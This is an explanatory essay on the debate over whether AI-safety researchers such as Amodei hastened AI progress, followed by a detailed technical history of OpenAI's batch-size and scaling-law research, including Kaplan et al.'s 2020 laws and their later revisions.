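People who worried about AI risk also disagreed about whether to scale up models. Christiano had helped invent RLHF and had been doing serious safety research since 2013. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy of scaling up within OpenAI and that Irving supported it. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling GPT-2.

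Amodei's reasoning in 2017 could have supported either pursuing scaling or avoiding it. He had said that the danger lay in prediction and action getting ahead of goals. Making a language model larger directly improves prediction, so by his own standard it makes the world safer only if it helps the work on goals even more. He had also told the blogger that the risk would be much higher if AGI turned out to need only existing methods and a lot of scaling. Someone who believed that could have decided to leave scaling alone, but Amodei decided that it was coming anyway and that safety research had to catch up quickly.

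### Ngo's charge of motivated reasoning

Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, which he joined in 2021. He argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to speed up AI while telling themselves they were making it safer. They justified their projects as helping "alignment", the effort to make AI do what people intend, more than they helped AI become more capable. To judge whether that is true, a researcher has to imagine what would have happened without the project. Many answers are possible, so someone who already wants to do the project can usually find one that makes it look beneficial.

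He thinks many of them did want to, because the work offered prestige, money and a feeling of importance. He includes himself, and says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Other people in the safety community might have challenged the reasoning, but he thinks they were too reluctant to criticize anyone powerful. The resulting research program differed very little from what a far-sighted person would have done just to make AI as capable as possible.

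Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for producing the opposite of one's stated goal. He does not claim to know whether faster progress has been bad for the world, but he argues that people who pessimize should not have great power, and he applies this criticism to Amodei by name. He writes that Amodei's racing at OpenAI did a lot to create the problem that Amodei now says he is solving by racing at Anthropic.

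The essay makes a stronger case for bad reasoning than for hidden motives. Ngo joined OpenAI after Amodei's group had left, so much of what he reports about their internal arguments is second-hand, and he often describes it as his understanding. His comparison with a far-sighted capabilities researcher also weakens his case about motives. If a sincere safety researcher and an ambitious capabilities researcher would both have built larger models and trained them on human feedback, we can't infer the group's motives from its having done so.

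Other critics of Anthropic's founders judge them by what they published rather than by their sincerity. The 2017 paper on human feedback emphasized that the method was efficient enough to use with the best systems of the day, and the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 showed competitors how to improve their models. These critics say that people who put safety first would have written about risks and tried to slow others down. The point about the 2017 paper is weak, because Amodei told the blogger that summer that safety research ought to be valuable as ordinary machine learning too, since that gave researchers feedback on whether their ideas worked.

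The objection to publishing the scaling laws is harder to answer. Ngo at first made it himself, writing that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even that paper. One commenter replied that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo conceded that he had no inside information and had assumed Amodei supported publication because Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. He withdrew the charge, although he still could not see how a paper could come out against the wishes of the team's leader. The claim that Amodei opposed publication is hearsay, and OpenAI could have had a commercial reason for the delay.

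### Replies from Anthropic and others

The head of Anthropic's team for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check, wrote the most detailed reply to Ngo's essay. He thinks safety and capabilities research overlap so much that a scientist who refuses to ask questions about one will do poor work on the other. He also defends starting with RLHF. More elaborate methods had been proposed, but he argues that without a simple one for comparison, nobody could have told whether the elaborate parts helped.

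He accepts that alignment research has made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and says he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano. But he disputes that the harm outweighed the benefit, and says Ngo treats the benefit as close to zero without showing that it is. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but says he would rethink his career if Ngo could prove the point. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably make that kind of comparison, so he prefers to ask whether people were rationalizing.

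Another commenter thinks honest disagreement explains more than self-deception. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable. On this view, Amodei and his critics could sincerely reach opposite conclusions about scaling.

A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the large laboratories, had spoken well of an OpenAI paper on RLHF. This was a later paper, about training models to summarize text, and Yudkowsky explained that he liked it because the researchers had measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too hard. Ngo said this moved him somewhat from thinking that the work had gone wrong in a predictable way toward thinking that it had been a reasonable bet.

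Anthropic's founders defend themselves partly by pointing to their departure from OpenAI. In an interview transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann said that he and his colleagues left because they felt safety was not the top priority there. That is evidence about why they left at the end of 2020, after they had built GPT-3. Their later decision not to release a chatbot is more telling. Anthropic had a working one before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Amodei has said that the company held it back for fear of speeding up a race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. The decision probably lost the company a great deal of business, which is hard to explain if its leaders cared only about winning. But it came two years after GPT-3, and the founders may have become more cautious in the meantime.

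Documents from 2018 to 2020 would be better evidence than more interviews, and some exist. Tech Brew reports that *The New Yorker*'s investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while working at OpenAI. According to Ngo, Amodei also wrote a long document in about 2018 that made the case for the "big blob of compute" and has never released it.

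## How the scaling laws were found

The measurements began with the practical question of how many machines can usefully share the work of training one neural network. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) answered it with a short formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, published in December 2018. With help from OpenAI's Dota team, they tested the formula on tasks ranging from reading handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. McCandlish did the work as an OpenAI Fellow, and Kaplan listed both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI as his affiliations. They thanked Paul Christiano for the initial ideas. Thirteen months later, the formula became one step in calculating how large a language model should be for a given amount of compute.

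### The gradient noise scale

At each training step, the computer computes a gradient, a list of numbers (one per parameter) that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. The true gradient is an average over all possible training examples, which would take far too long to compute at every step, so the computer estimates it from a sample, called a batch. Different machines can process different parts of a batch at the same time, so a larger batch can be split among more machines.

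Increasing the batch size helps less as the batch grows. A very small batch gives an estimate of the gradient that is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step much more useful. A very large batch gives an almost exact estimate, and two such batches would give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation for almost no benefit.

McCandlish and colleagues wanted to predict where the change happens. Let *G* be the true gradient and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. The trace of Σ, written tr(Σ), adds up the variances of all the gradient's components. The simple form of the gradient noise scale is

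*B*<sub>simple</sub> = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

Averaging over *B* independent examples divides the variance by *B*. If the total variance is 500 times the squared length of the gradient, the noise scale is 500, and the expected squared error of an estimate from a batch of 500 examples equals that squared length.

To see why this number limits the useful batch size, suppose the computer takes a step of size ε against the estimated gradient. To second order, the expected change in the loss is

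−ε|*G*|² + ½ε²(*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*)

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The first term is the benefit of moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise increases it. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

Δ*L* = Δ*L*<sub>max</sub> / (1 + *B*<sub>noise</sub>/*B*), with *B*<sub>noise</sub> = tr(*H*Σ) / *G*ᵀ*HG*

Here Δ*L*<sub>max</sub> is the improvement from a step with no noise. A batch size equal to the noise scale gives half that improvement. *B*<sub>noise</sub> is a version of the noise scale that gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and it reduces to *B*<sub>simple</sub> when the curvature is the same in every direction. The researchers mostly measured *B*<sub>simple</sub> because measuring it takes almost no extra computation. When several machines shared a batch, they could estimate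 it by comparing the length of the gradient before and after averaging across the machines.

They acknowledged the "many unfounded assumptions" in this derivation. It covers a single step, taken with the best possible step size, on a loss surface smooth enough for a second-order approximation. A real training run has thousands of steps, and the best choice for the next one may be poor for the run as a whole, so the formula has to be justified by the experiments.

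### Training steps against examples

The formula for one step leads to a trade-off for a full run. If each noisy step makes only 1/(1 + *B*<sub>noise</sub>/*B*) of the progress of a noiseless one, training needs 1 + *B*<sub>noise</sub>/*B* times as many steps. The number of examples processed is the number of steps times the batch size. If the noise scale stays constant, the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E* are

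*S* = *S*<sub>min</sub>(1 + *B*<sub>noise</sub>/*B*) and *E* = *E*<sub>min</sub>(1 + *B*/*B*<sub>noise</sub>)

*S*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of steps that could reach the target with any batch size, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of examples. Rearranging and multiplying gives

(*S*/*S*<sub>min</sub> − 1)(*E*/*E*<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps, and their theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum of each. A batch ten times larger takes only 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of examples, and with a batch ten times smaller, the two figures swap. The number of steps determines how long training takes, because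 steps run one after another, and the number of examples determines how much computing the laboratory pays for.

### Tests from handwritten digits to Dota

For each task, the researchers trained networks at many batch sizes and searched for the best step size at each one. They recorded how many steps and examples each run needed to reach a given level of performance, fitted the trade-off curve and read off the critical batch size. They then compared it with the noise scale from a single training run. These are the averages over training:

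| Task | Counted in | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | Images | 200 | 900 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | Images | 500 | 4,000 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR10) | Images | 900 | 2,000 |
| Classifying larger photographs (ImageNet) | Images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing and rebuilding house numbers (autoencoder) | Images | 40 | 2 |
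| The same with added randomness (variational autoencoder) | Images | 200 | 10 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | Tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Seven Atari games | Frames | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Dota 2, one player a side | Frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five players a side | Frames | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The critical batch size varies by a factor of more than 100,000 across these tasks, and the noise scale usually predicts it to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to save a laboratory a long search, but not to choose a batch size precisely. The prediction was twenty times too low for both autoencoders and eight times too high for house-number classification, and the researchers had no explanation for the direction of the errors. They did not measure the critical batch size for the full game of Dota. The figure in the table is only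 a lower bound, based on the batch size the Dota team was already using.

The prediction for text was among the best. The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, in three sizes on the text task. At the same loss, all three had roughly the same noise scale. The larger networks ended with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss. This made the later work much easier, because researchers could estimate the right batch size from the current loss without considering the size of the model.

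The noise scale also rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more. The three researchers suggested why in *How AI training scales* (2018), an OpenAI post for general readers. An image classifier might first learn edges and textures, for which a few images are enough, and only later learn to recognize cats and dogs, for which it can use many more images at once. They expected more capable models to tolerate larger batches for the same reason, which would remove one possible limit on the growth of training compute. By their count, the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. They wrote that its continued growth "emphasizes the urgency of research" into making AI systems safe.

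The 2018 paper states a broader aim of understanding how learning scales with compute and data. It credits Joel Hestness and colleagues with studying the same question for model size in 2017.

### What the 2020 study varied and held fixed

For the January 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues changed one factor at a time across a wide range. Their datasets, for example, varied from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received a minimum score from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worthwhile.

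Most other settings stayed the same. The standard model was a Transformer that read passages of 1,024 tokens. It trained for 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 passages, or 524,288 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell gradually to zero.

To check whether a model's shape mattered, the researchers kept the number of parameters fixed and changed their arrangement. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers, the shape of GPT-2. This let them describe a model's size by its parameter count alone. The type of network still mattered. Henighan's LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where a model has more text to draw on.

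They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. The loss was somewhat higher on these, but it fell with model size at nearly the same rate, so the trend was not limited to pages popular on Reddit.

The paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the work, with equal contributions. It doesn't specify which parts of the analysis each of them did, so readers can't tell from it who proposed a particular equation.

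### Separate laws for parameters, data and compute

To isolate each factor, the researchers tried to make sure that neither of the others was holding the model back. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until they had nearly stopped improving. For data, they trained one 36-layer model, with about 700 million parameters, on smaller and smaller portions of the text, stopping each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. For compute, they looked for the model that reached the lowest loss with each budget. The fitted laws are:

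| Limiting factor | Loss | Range of the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup> | A factor of a million |
| Training tokens, *D* | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)<sup>0.095</sup> | A factor of about a thousand |
| Training compute, *C*<sub>min</sub>, in petaflop-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>0.050</sup> | A factor of a hundred million |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. *C*<sub>min</sub> is the compute a run would have needed with very small batches, which waste the least compute.

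For example, the first law predicts a loss of about 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters and plenty of data. A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 16 percent, a tenfold increase in data by 20 percent, and a tenfold increase in compute by 11 percent.

Each large constant is the value at which its formula would give a loss of 1. Kaplan and colleagues said that these constants have no fundamental meaning, because dividing text into tokens differently would change them. The exponents matter more because they determine how quickly the loss falls.

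The researchers found that power laws fitted much better than other curves, such as logarithms. They left out models with a single layer, because moving from one layer to two produced a visible bump in the trend. When they fitted the law for parameters, they also left out the largest models, which had not finished improving. They reported that including these models would have changed the fit only slightly. The law for data rests on the narrowest range of measurements, because the datasets differed in size by a factor of only about a thousand, compared with a hundred million for compute.

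### One formula for parameters and data

In practice, a model can be short of both parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into a single formula, choosing its shape partly from general principles and partly because it fitted the measurements:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>α<sub>N</sub>/α<sub>D</sub></sup> + *D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*]<sup>α<sub>D</sub></sup>

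Fitting all the runs together gave α<sub>N</sub> = 0.076, α<sub>D</sub> = 0.103, *N*<sub>c</sub> = 6.4 × 10¹³ and *D*<sub>c</sub> = 1.8 × 10¹³. These differ a little from the separate fits. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and the loss depends only on the number of parameters. With an unlimited number of parameters, the first term disappears. In between, the larger term dominates, as these values calculated from the formula show:

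| Parameters | 2.3 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.86 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.62 | 2.37 | 2.32 |

Ten times the data lowers the larger model's loss by 0.25 but the smaller model's by only 0.09, because the smaller model is already close to the lowest loss it can reach.

The researchers used the formula to work out how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text. They estimated that a model with *N* parameters needs about 5,000 × *N*<sup>0.74</sup> tokens, so a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, which is almost exactly what they had, and their largest models did overfit slightly.

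The formula fit poorly for the smallest dataset, which had about 22 million tokens. One pass through it took only 40 training steps, and the models began to overfit very early. The researchers did not investigate such small datasets thoroughly. They also kept dropout, a common method of reducing overfitting, fixed in all their experiments, so a laboratory that adjusted it might need less data.

This requirement applies to models trained until they stop improving. It doesn't determine the best use of a fixed compute budget, because stopping earlier might free enough compute to train a larger model.

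### How the batch-size result changed the compute law

The group estimated the compute used in a run as *C* = 6*NBS*, where *N* is the number of parameters, *B* is the batch size in tokens and *S* is the number of steps. Since *B* times *S* is the number of tokens processed, this amounts to six operations per parameter per token. The estimate leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and the part of the computation that grows with the length of the passage. The second omission matters little for the wide models that made up most of the study.

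The fixed batch size caused a larger problem. When the researchers measured the critical batch size for Transformers, they again found that it depended on the loss and not directly on the size of the model:

*B*<sub>crit</sub> = 2 × 10⁸ / *L*<sup>1/0.21</sup> tokens

This gives about 90,000 tokens at a loss of 5 and about a million at a loss of 3. The standard batch of 524,288 tokens was therefore much too large for weak models and smaller than necessary for the best ones. Comparing models at equal compute would have put the small models at a disadvantage, because the batch size had wasted most of their compute.

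The trade-off from 2018 gave the correction. If a run at batch size *B* used compute *C*, the same result with very small batches would have needed

*C*<sub>min</sub> = *C* / (1 + *B*/*B*<sub>crit</sub>)

*C*<sub>min</sub> is about 15 percent of the compute used at a loss of 5 and about two-thirds at a loss of 3. The correction therefore spreads the same improvement in loss over a wider range of compute, which lowered the exponent for compute from 0.057 to 0.050.

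The correction had a greater effect on the recommended model size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that, without the correction, model size grows with compute as *C*<sup>0.88</sup>. The correction lowered the exponent to 0.73. Without the earlier work, the 2020 advice would have favored large models even more heavily, calling for 7.6 times the parameters and only 1.3 times the data for ten times the compute.

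### The compute-optimal calculation

The group also derived the best split from a formula for how the loss falls during training, which assumes that data is plentiful:

*L*(*N*, *S*<sub>min</sub>) = (6.5 × 10¹³/*N*)<sup>0.077</sup> + (2,100/*S*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>0.76</sup>

*S*<sub>min</sub> is the number of steps that the run would have needed with very large batches. The first term is the lowest loss that a model of that size can reach, and the second is the amount by which the loss still exceeds that limit. A small model needs little compute per step but soon gets close to its limit. A large model has a lower limit, but each step takes more compute, so increasing *N* on a fixed compute budget means training for fewer steps. The best choice of *N* is the one that minimizes the total loss.

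By this calculation, a laboratory should stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above the lowest the model could reach. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers normally continued until it was about 2 percent above. Training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping earlier reaches the same loss in about an eighth as many steps, with 65 percent less compute.

The exponent for compute follows from the other three. To lower the loss by a given factor, the model size, batch size and number of steps each have to grow by that factor raised to the power of 1/α, with a different α for each. Compute is proportional to their product, so the powers add:

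1/α<sub>C</sub> = 1/α<sub>N</sub> + 1/α<sub>B</sub> + 1/α<sub>S</sub> ≈ 13.2 + 4.8 + 1.3

This gives α<sub>C</sub> ≈ 0.052, close to the measured 0.050. Model size should then grow as compute raised to the power α<sub>C</sub>/α<sub>N</sub>. The paper gives this exponent as 0.71, although the rounded constants give 0.68. The measured value was 0.73. The agreement is reassuring but isn't an independent test, because the constants and the measurements came from the same training runs.

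With the measured exponents, increasing the compute budget from one petaflop-day to ten has these effects:

| Quantity | 1 petaflop-day | 10 petaflop-days | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 10<sup>0.73</sup> ≈ 5.4 |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 37 billion | 10<sup>0.27</sup> ≈ 1.9 |
| Critical batch size, in tokens | 2.0 million | 3.5 million | 10<sup>0.24</sup> ≈ 1.7 |
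| Minimum number of steps | 5,400 | 5,800 | 10<sup>0.03</sup> ≈ 1.07 |
| Loss | 2.66 | 2.37 | 10<sup>−0.050</sup> ≈ 0.89 |

The increases in parameters and tokens multiply to give the tenfold increase in compute. The budgets are given as *C*<sub>min</sub>, and a laboratory that trained at the critical batch size would use twice as much. Most of the extra data goes into larger batches, so training the larger model takes hardly any more steps. Each step involves more work, but a laboratory with enough machines could divide that work among them.

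The second column is already a forecast, because the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. A small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the forecast the further it extends beyond the data. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 155 times larger if the exponent is 0.73, but about 63 times larger if it is 0.60.

The best model size was also hard to measure precisely because the loss changes very little near the optimum. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. That is convenient for a laboratory planning a single model.

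In 2022, DeepMind's researchers revised the recommended split in favor of much more data. The 2024 paper reproduced the original result with a similar setup and then changed one choice at a time. Counting the operations in the network's last layer lowered the uncorrected exponent from about 0.88 to 0.70, and correcting the warmup, the early period when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Kaplan and colleagues had acknowledged a related weakness in their own work, that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs, although they suspected that these might work better.

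They had also noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows only as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>, a shortage of data should eventually slow the fall in loss to roughly *C*<sup>−0.03</sup>. But the compute law predicts that the loss keeps falling as *C*<sup>−0.050</sup>, eventually below what is possible with that much data. They estimated that the two laws would cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, at a loss of about 1.7. These numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They concluded that at least one law had to break down by then, and guessed that a model might at that point have learned everything it reliably could from text.

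### Images, video and mathematics

The 2020 paper left open whether the laws applied only to language. Amodei pushed for a broad study, and nine months later *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported results for images, video, captioned pictures, and mathematical problems. The researchers converted each kind of data into a sequence of tokens and trained Transformers to predict the next token. For the smallest images, which were 8 by 8 pixels, each token was the brightness of one color in one pixel.

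Their formula adds a constant to the power law:

*L*(*x*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*x*₀/*x*)<sup>α</sup>

Here *x* is the model size or the compute, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that scaling cannot remove. If a large enough Transformer could learn the data perfectly, *L*<sub>∞</sub> would measure the randomness in the data, and the remaining term would measure how much the model still had to learn.

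| Data | *L*<sub>∞</sub> from the compute law | Exponent for compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | No meaningful estimate yet | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The exponents for compute differ widely, so loss falls much faster with added compute for some kinds of data than for others. For the 8-pixel images, a model with about a billion parameters had almost nothing left to learn. The constant *L*<sub>∞</sub> is harder to interpret for mathematics. Each problem has one correct answer, so a perfect model would have a loss of zero, but the fits gave constants of 0.14 for compute and 0.28 for model size. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the lowest possible loss.

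The last column surprised the researchers more. In every domain, the best model size grew roughly as *C*<sup>0.7</sup>, which seemed to confirm the advice to spend most new compute on larger models. But only the figure for language was corrected for batch size, because the group had not measured the critical batch size in each domain. Henighan and colleagues expected the correction to have a small effect for large models. For language, however, it had changed the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, so the close agreement could be partly a coincidence.

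The researchers found the same conflict between the data and compute laws in their image models. They suggested that models learn more from each example as they grow, until they reach the limit set by the data, and that the best balance between model size and data might then change. They treated this balance as provisional more than a year before DeepMind revised it.

They also tested whether a lower loss made the models more useful by taking models trained to predict pixels and training them further to name the object in a picture. The error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, even after the loss on pixel prediction had almost stopped improving. The last small reductions in loss evidently reflected information that was useful for recognizing objects.

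The mathematics results were less encouraging. Larger models did better on problems harder than any they had trained on, but only because they also did better on the training problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss performed about equally on the harder problems.

Other tests, on models from the GPT-3 family, showed that a smooth trend can hide what looks like a sudden change in behavior. The researchers asked each model to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave almost no probability to a correct answer. Medium-sized ones favored George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right, even though the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size.

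Kaplan and McCandlish again led the research, but the division of labor had changed since January. Henighan, who had contributed comparison experiments to the first study, now ran the image and video experiments and maintained the code. Kaplan ran the mathematics experiments, led the data analysis and wrote the paper. Mor Katz worked on pictures and captions, and Schulman was one of four people who collaborated on video.

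### Transfer from English to Python

All these laws describe models trained from scratch on one kind of data. In practice, laboratories often pre-train a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller, specialized one. The gain from pre-training is called transfer. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (February 2021) measured this gain for models pre-trained on English text and fine-tuned on Python code.

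They measured transfer as an amount of data. Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on some Python. A model of the same size that had never read English would need more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, *D*<sub>T</sub>. For small fine-tuning datasets, they found

*D*<sub>T</sub> = 1.9 × 10⁴ × *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>0.18</sup> × *N*<sup>0.38</sup>

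where *D*<sub>F</sub> is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and *N* is again the number of parameters. One of their examples is a model with 40 million parameters that they fine-tuned on 300,000 characters. Reading English beforehand was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model had actually seen. The fitted formula gives about 475 times, which is some indication of its precision.

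The exponent for model size is about twice the exponent for data. Making a model ten times larger therefore increases the gain from transfer about as much as fine-tuning it on a hundred times more Python. This gave laboratories another reason to prefer large models, especially for tasks with little data. One of the paper's examples of such data is human judgments about which summary of a text is better, which are expensive to collect.

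Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to GPT-3. They estimated that its training on text was equivalent to training on about 370 million characters of Python before it had seen any examples, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply that figure by 2.8. They called these estimates speculative because they involved a model a hundred times larger, and datasets 100,000 times smaller, than any they had tested.

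Web pages contain some Python, so the models might have learned it directly during pre-training. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. If the Python already there had explained the whole effect, the effective data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5 instead, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from text.

Pre-training could also make models worse. When Python data was plentiful, small models pre-trained on English performed worse than models trained only on Python, and more fine-tuning data did not close the gap. The researchers called this ossification, as if the parameters had hardened and could no longer adapt. They had done little to tune the training for this case, and larger models might behave differently.

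Hernandez led the project and did most of the experiments, analysis and writing. Kaplan advised him from the start, McCandlish oversaw the work and prepared the dataset, and Henighan maintained the code. The paper appeared under OpenAI's name just after the group began leaving for Anthropic.

The formula in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* has had less support than the laws for language. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and the fit broke down for larger fine-tuning datasets. The formula also has no term for the amount of pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula that includes this term and predicts the loss directly. Hernandez and colleagues had also wanted to predict the loss, by putting the transferred data into the joint formula from January 2020. But when they fitted that formula to their models trained only on Python,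 the fit was too poor to use. They thought more careful tuning would probably have fixed it.

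## What training in physics contributed

The influence of physics is clearest in the later theories that try to explain why the scaling laws hold. It can also be seen in the questions the group asked and in how it chose its formulas. It is harder to see in much of the other work behind the laws, which was ordinary for an AI laboratory, such as collecting web pages, writing fast code and keeping dozens of training runs going.

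### Naive questions about large trends

In his 2025 talk, Kaplan traced the work to "the dumbest possible question", which he said physicists learn to ask. People in the 2010s were saying that big data mattered, so he asked how big the data should be and how much it helped. They had also noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. He remembered AI researchers telling him that learning converged exponentially, and he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

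Whether loss falls exponentially or as a power law matters to anyone paying for training. Suppose that increasing a model's size from one unit to two cuts its loss by 5 percent. If the loss falls exponentially, each further unit cuts it by another 5 percent, and at 100 units less than 1 percent of the original loss remains. If it follows a power law, it takes another doubling to cut the loss by another 5 percent, and at 100 units 71 percent remains. A laboratory would soon have little left to gain in the exponential case, but under a power law it could keep improving its models for as long as it could afford to double their size. The two curves agree at the first doubling, so researchers have to measure over a wide range of model sizes to tell them apart.

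Kaplan also argued that precision has a practical use, because researchers can't tell whether a new method beats the trend until they know the trend exactly. In his view, the most valuable improvement is a steeper slope, since it increases the gain from every additional unit of compute.

When the interviewer asked whether ideas such as symmetry or renormalization had helped, Kaplan named only one technical tool, approximations that become accurate when matrices are very large. He added that these were well known in mathematics too. He had already said that the work "wasn't necessarily literally applying quantum field theory to AI."

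This is a recollection from more than five years later. Researchers at Baidu had also published power laws for neural networks in 2017, so physicists were not the only ones asking the question. The habit of looking past details also had a drawback, because small choices in counting and training caused much of the error in the group's recommended model size. Kaplan now mostly uses scaling laws to check whether a training run is broken, since apparent failures of the laws have so often turned out to be mistakes in training. That is sensible for finding bugs, but it could make a real break in the trend harder to recognize.

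### Choosing the joint formula

The best written evidence of a physicist's method is the argument that Kaplan and colleagues gave for their joint formula, with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>α<sub>N</sub>/α<sub>D</sub></sup> + *D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*]<sup>α<sub>D</sub></sup>

They settled on this shape by listing what any acceptable formula would have to do.

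"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" required its formula for loss to keep the same form when the vocabulary changed, much as physicists require a law to hold in both meters and feet. The tokens in the paper's dataset averaged 4.3 characters. If every character were its own token, the same text would contain 4.3 times as many tokens, and the same total loss would give an average 4.3 times smaller, even though the model would be no better at predicting the text. The formula should therefore keep its form when the whole loss is multiplied by a constant λ. It does, because multiplying *D*<sub>c</sub> by λ<sup>1/α<sub>D</sub></sup> and *N*<sub>c</sub> by λ<sup>1/α<sub>N</sub></sup> multiplies the loss by λ without changing the exponents. In this example *N*<sub>c</sub> would shrink by a factor of about 200 million, so its value means little by itself.

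The formula also had to reduce to the simple law for data when model size is unlimited, and to the simple law for parameters when data is unlimited. Those two laws determine all four constants, so the joint formula has no extra constant to adjust if the fit is poor.

The last requirement concerned very large datasets. Overfitting comes from accidents in the sample of text, and the variance of a sample average falls as 1/*D*. The researchers therefore wanted a formula that they could expand in whole powers of 1/*D*. Writing *A* for the term that contains *N*, the expansion begins

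*L* ≈ *A*<sup>α<sub>D</sub></sup> (1 + α<sub>D</sub>*D*<sub>c</sub>/(*AD*) + …)

so doubling an already large dataset halves the remaining penalty for limited data. This is why the formula treats *N* and *D* differently. A more symmetrical version would have lacked such an expansion and needed another constant. Kaplan and colleagues called this requirement speculative, and said that without measurements they would not have been very confident in it. They considered the good fit the most important argument for the formula.

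Invariance, limiting cases and series expansions are standard tools of theoretical physics, but other researchers use them too. Four months earlier, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, had derived a joint formula from a list of requirements of their own. Several of them worked at MIT's computer science laboratory. They required that a model of zero size do no better than guessing, that the error level off when either the model or the dataset stops growing, and that some error always remain. Apart from a correction for very small models and datasets, their formula was a sum:

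error ≈ *an*<sup>−α</sup> + *bm*<sup>−β</sup> + *c*

Here *n* is the amount of data and *m* is the size of the model. They predicted the error at full scale on a large image dataset and a collection of Wikipedia articles, using models up to a sixteenth of full size and up to an eighth of the data. Their predictions had an average relative error below 5 percent.

Reasoning from limiting cases therefore didn't require a physicist. The distinctive feature of the 2020 formula is its expansion in 1/*D*, which the field did not keep. DeepMind's 2022 study used the same kind of sum as Rosenfeld's, including the constant for the loss that never goes away.

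### The dimension of the data

The 2020 paper compared its results to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Physicists later derived that law from the statistics of molecules. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory to explain their results, "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed", but admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws.

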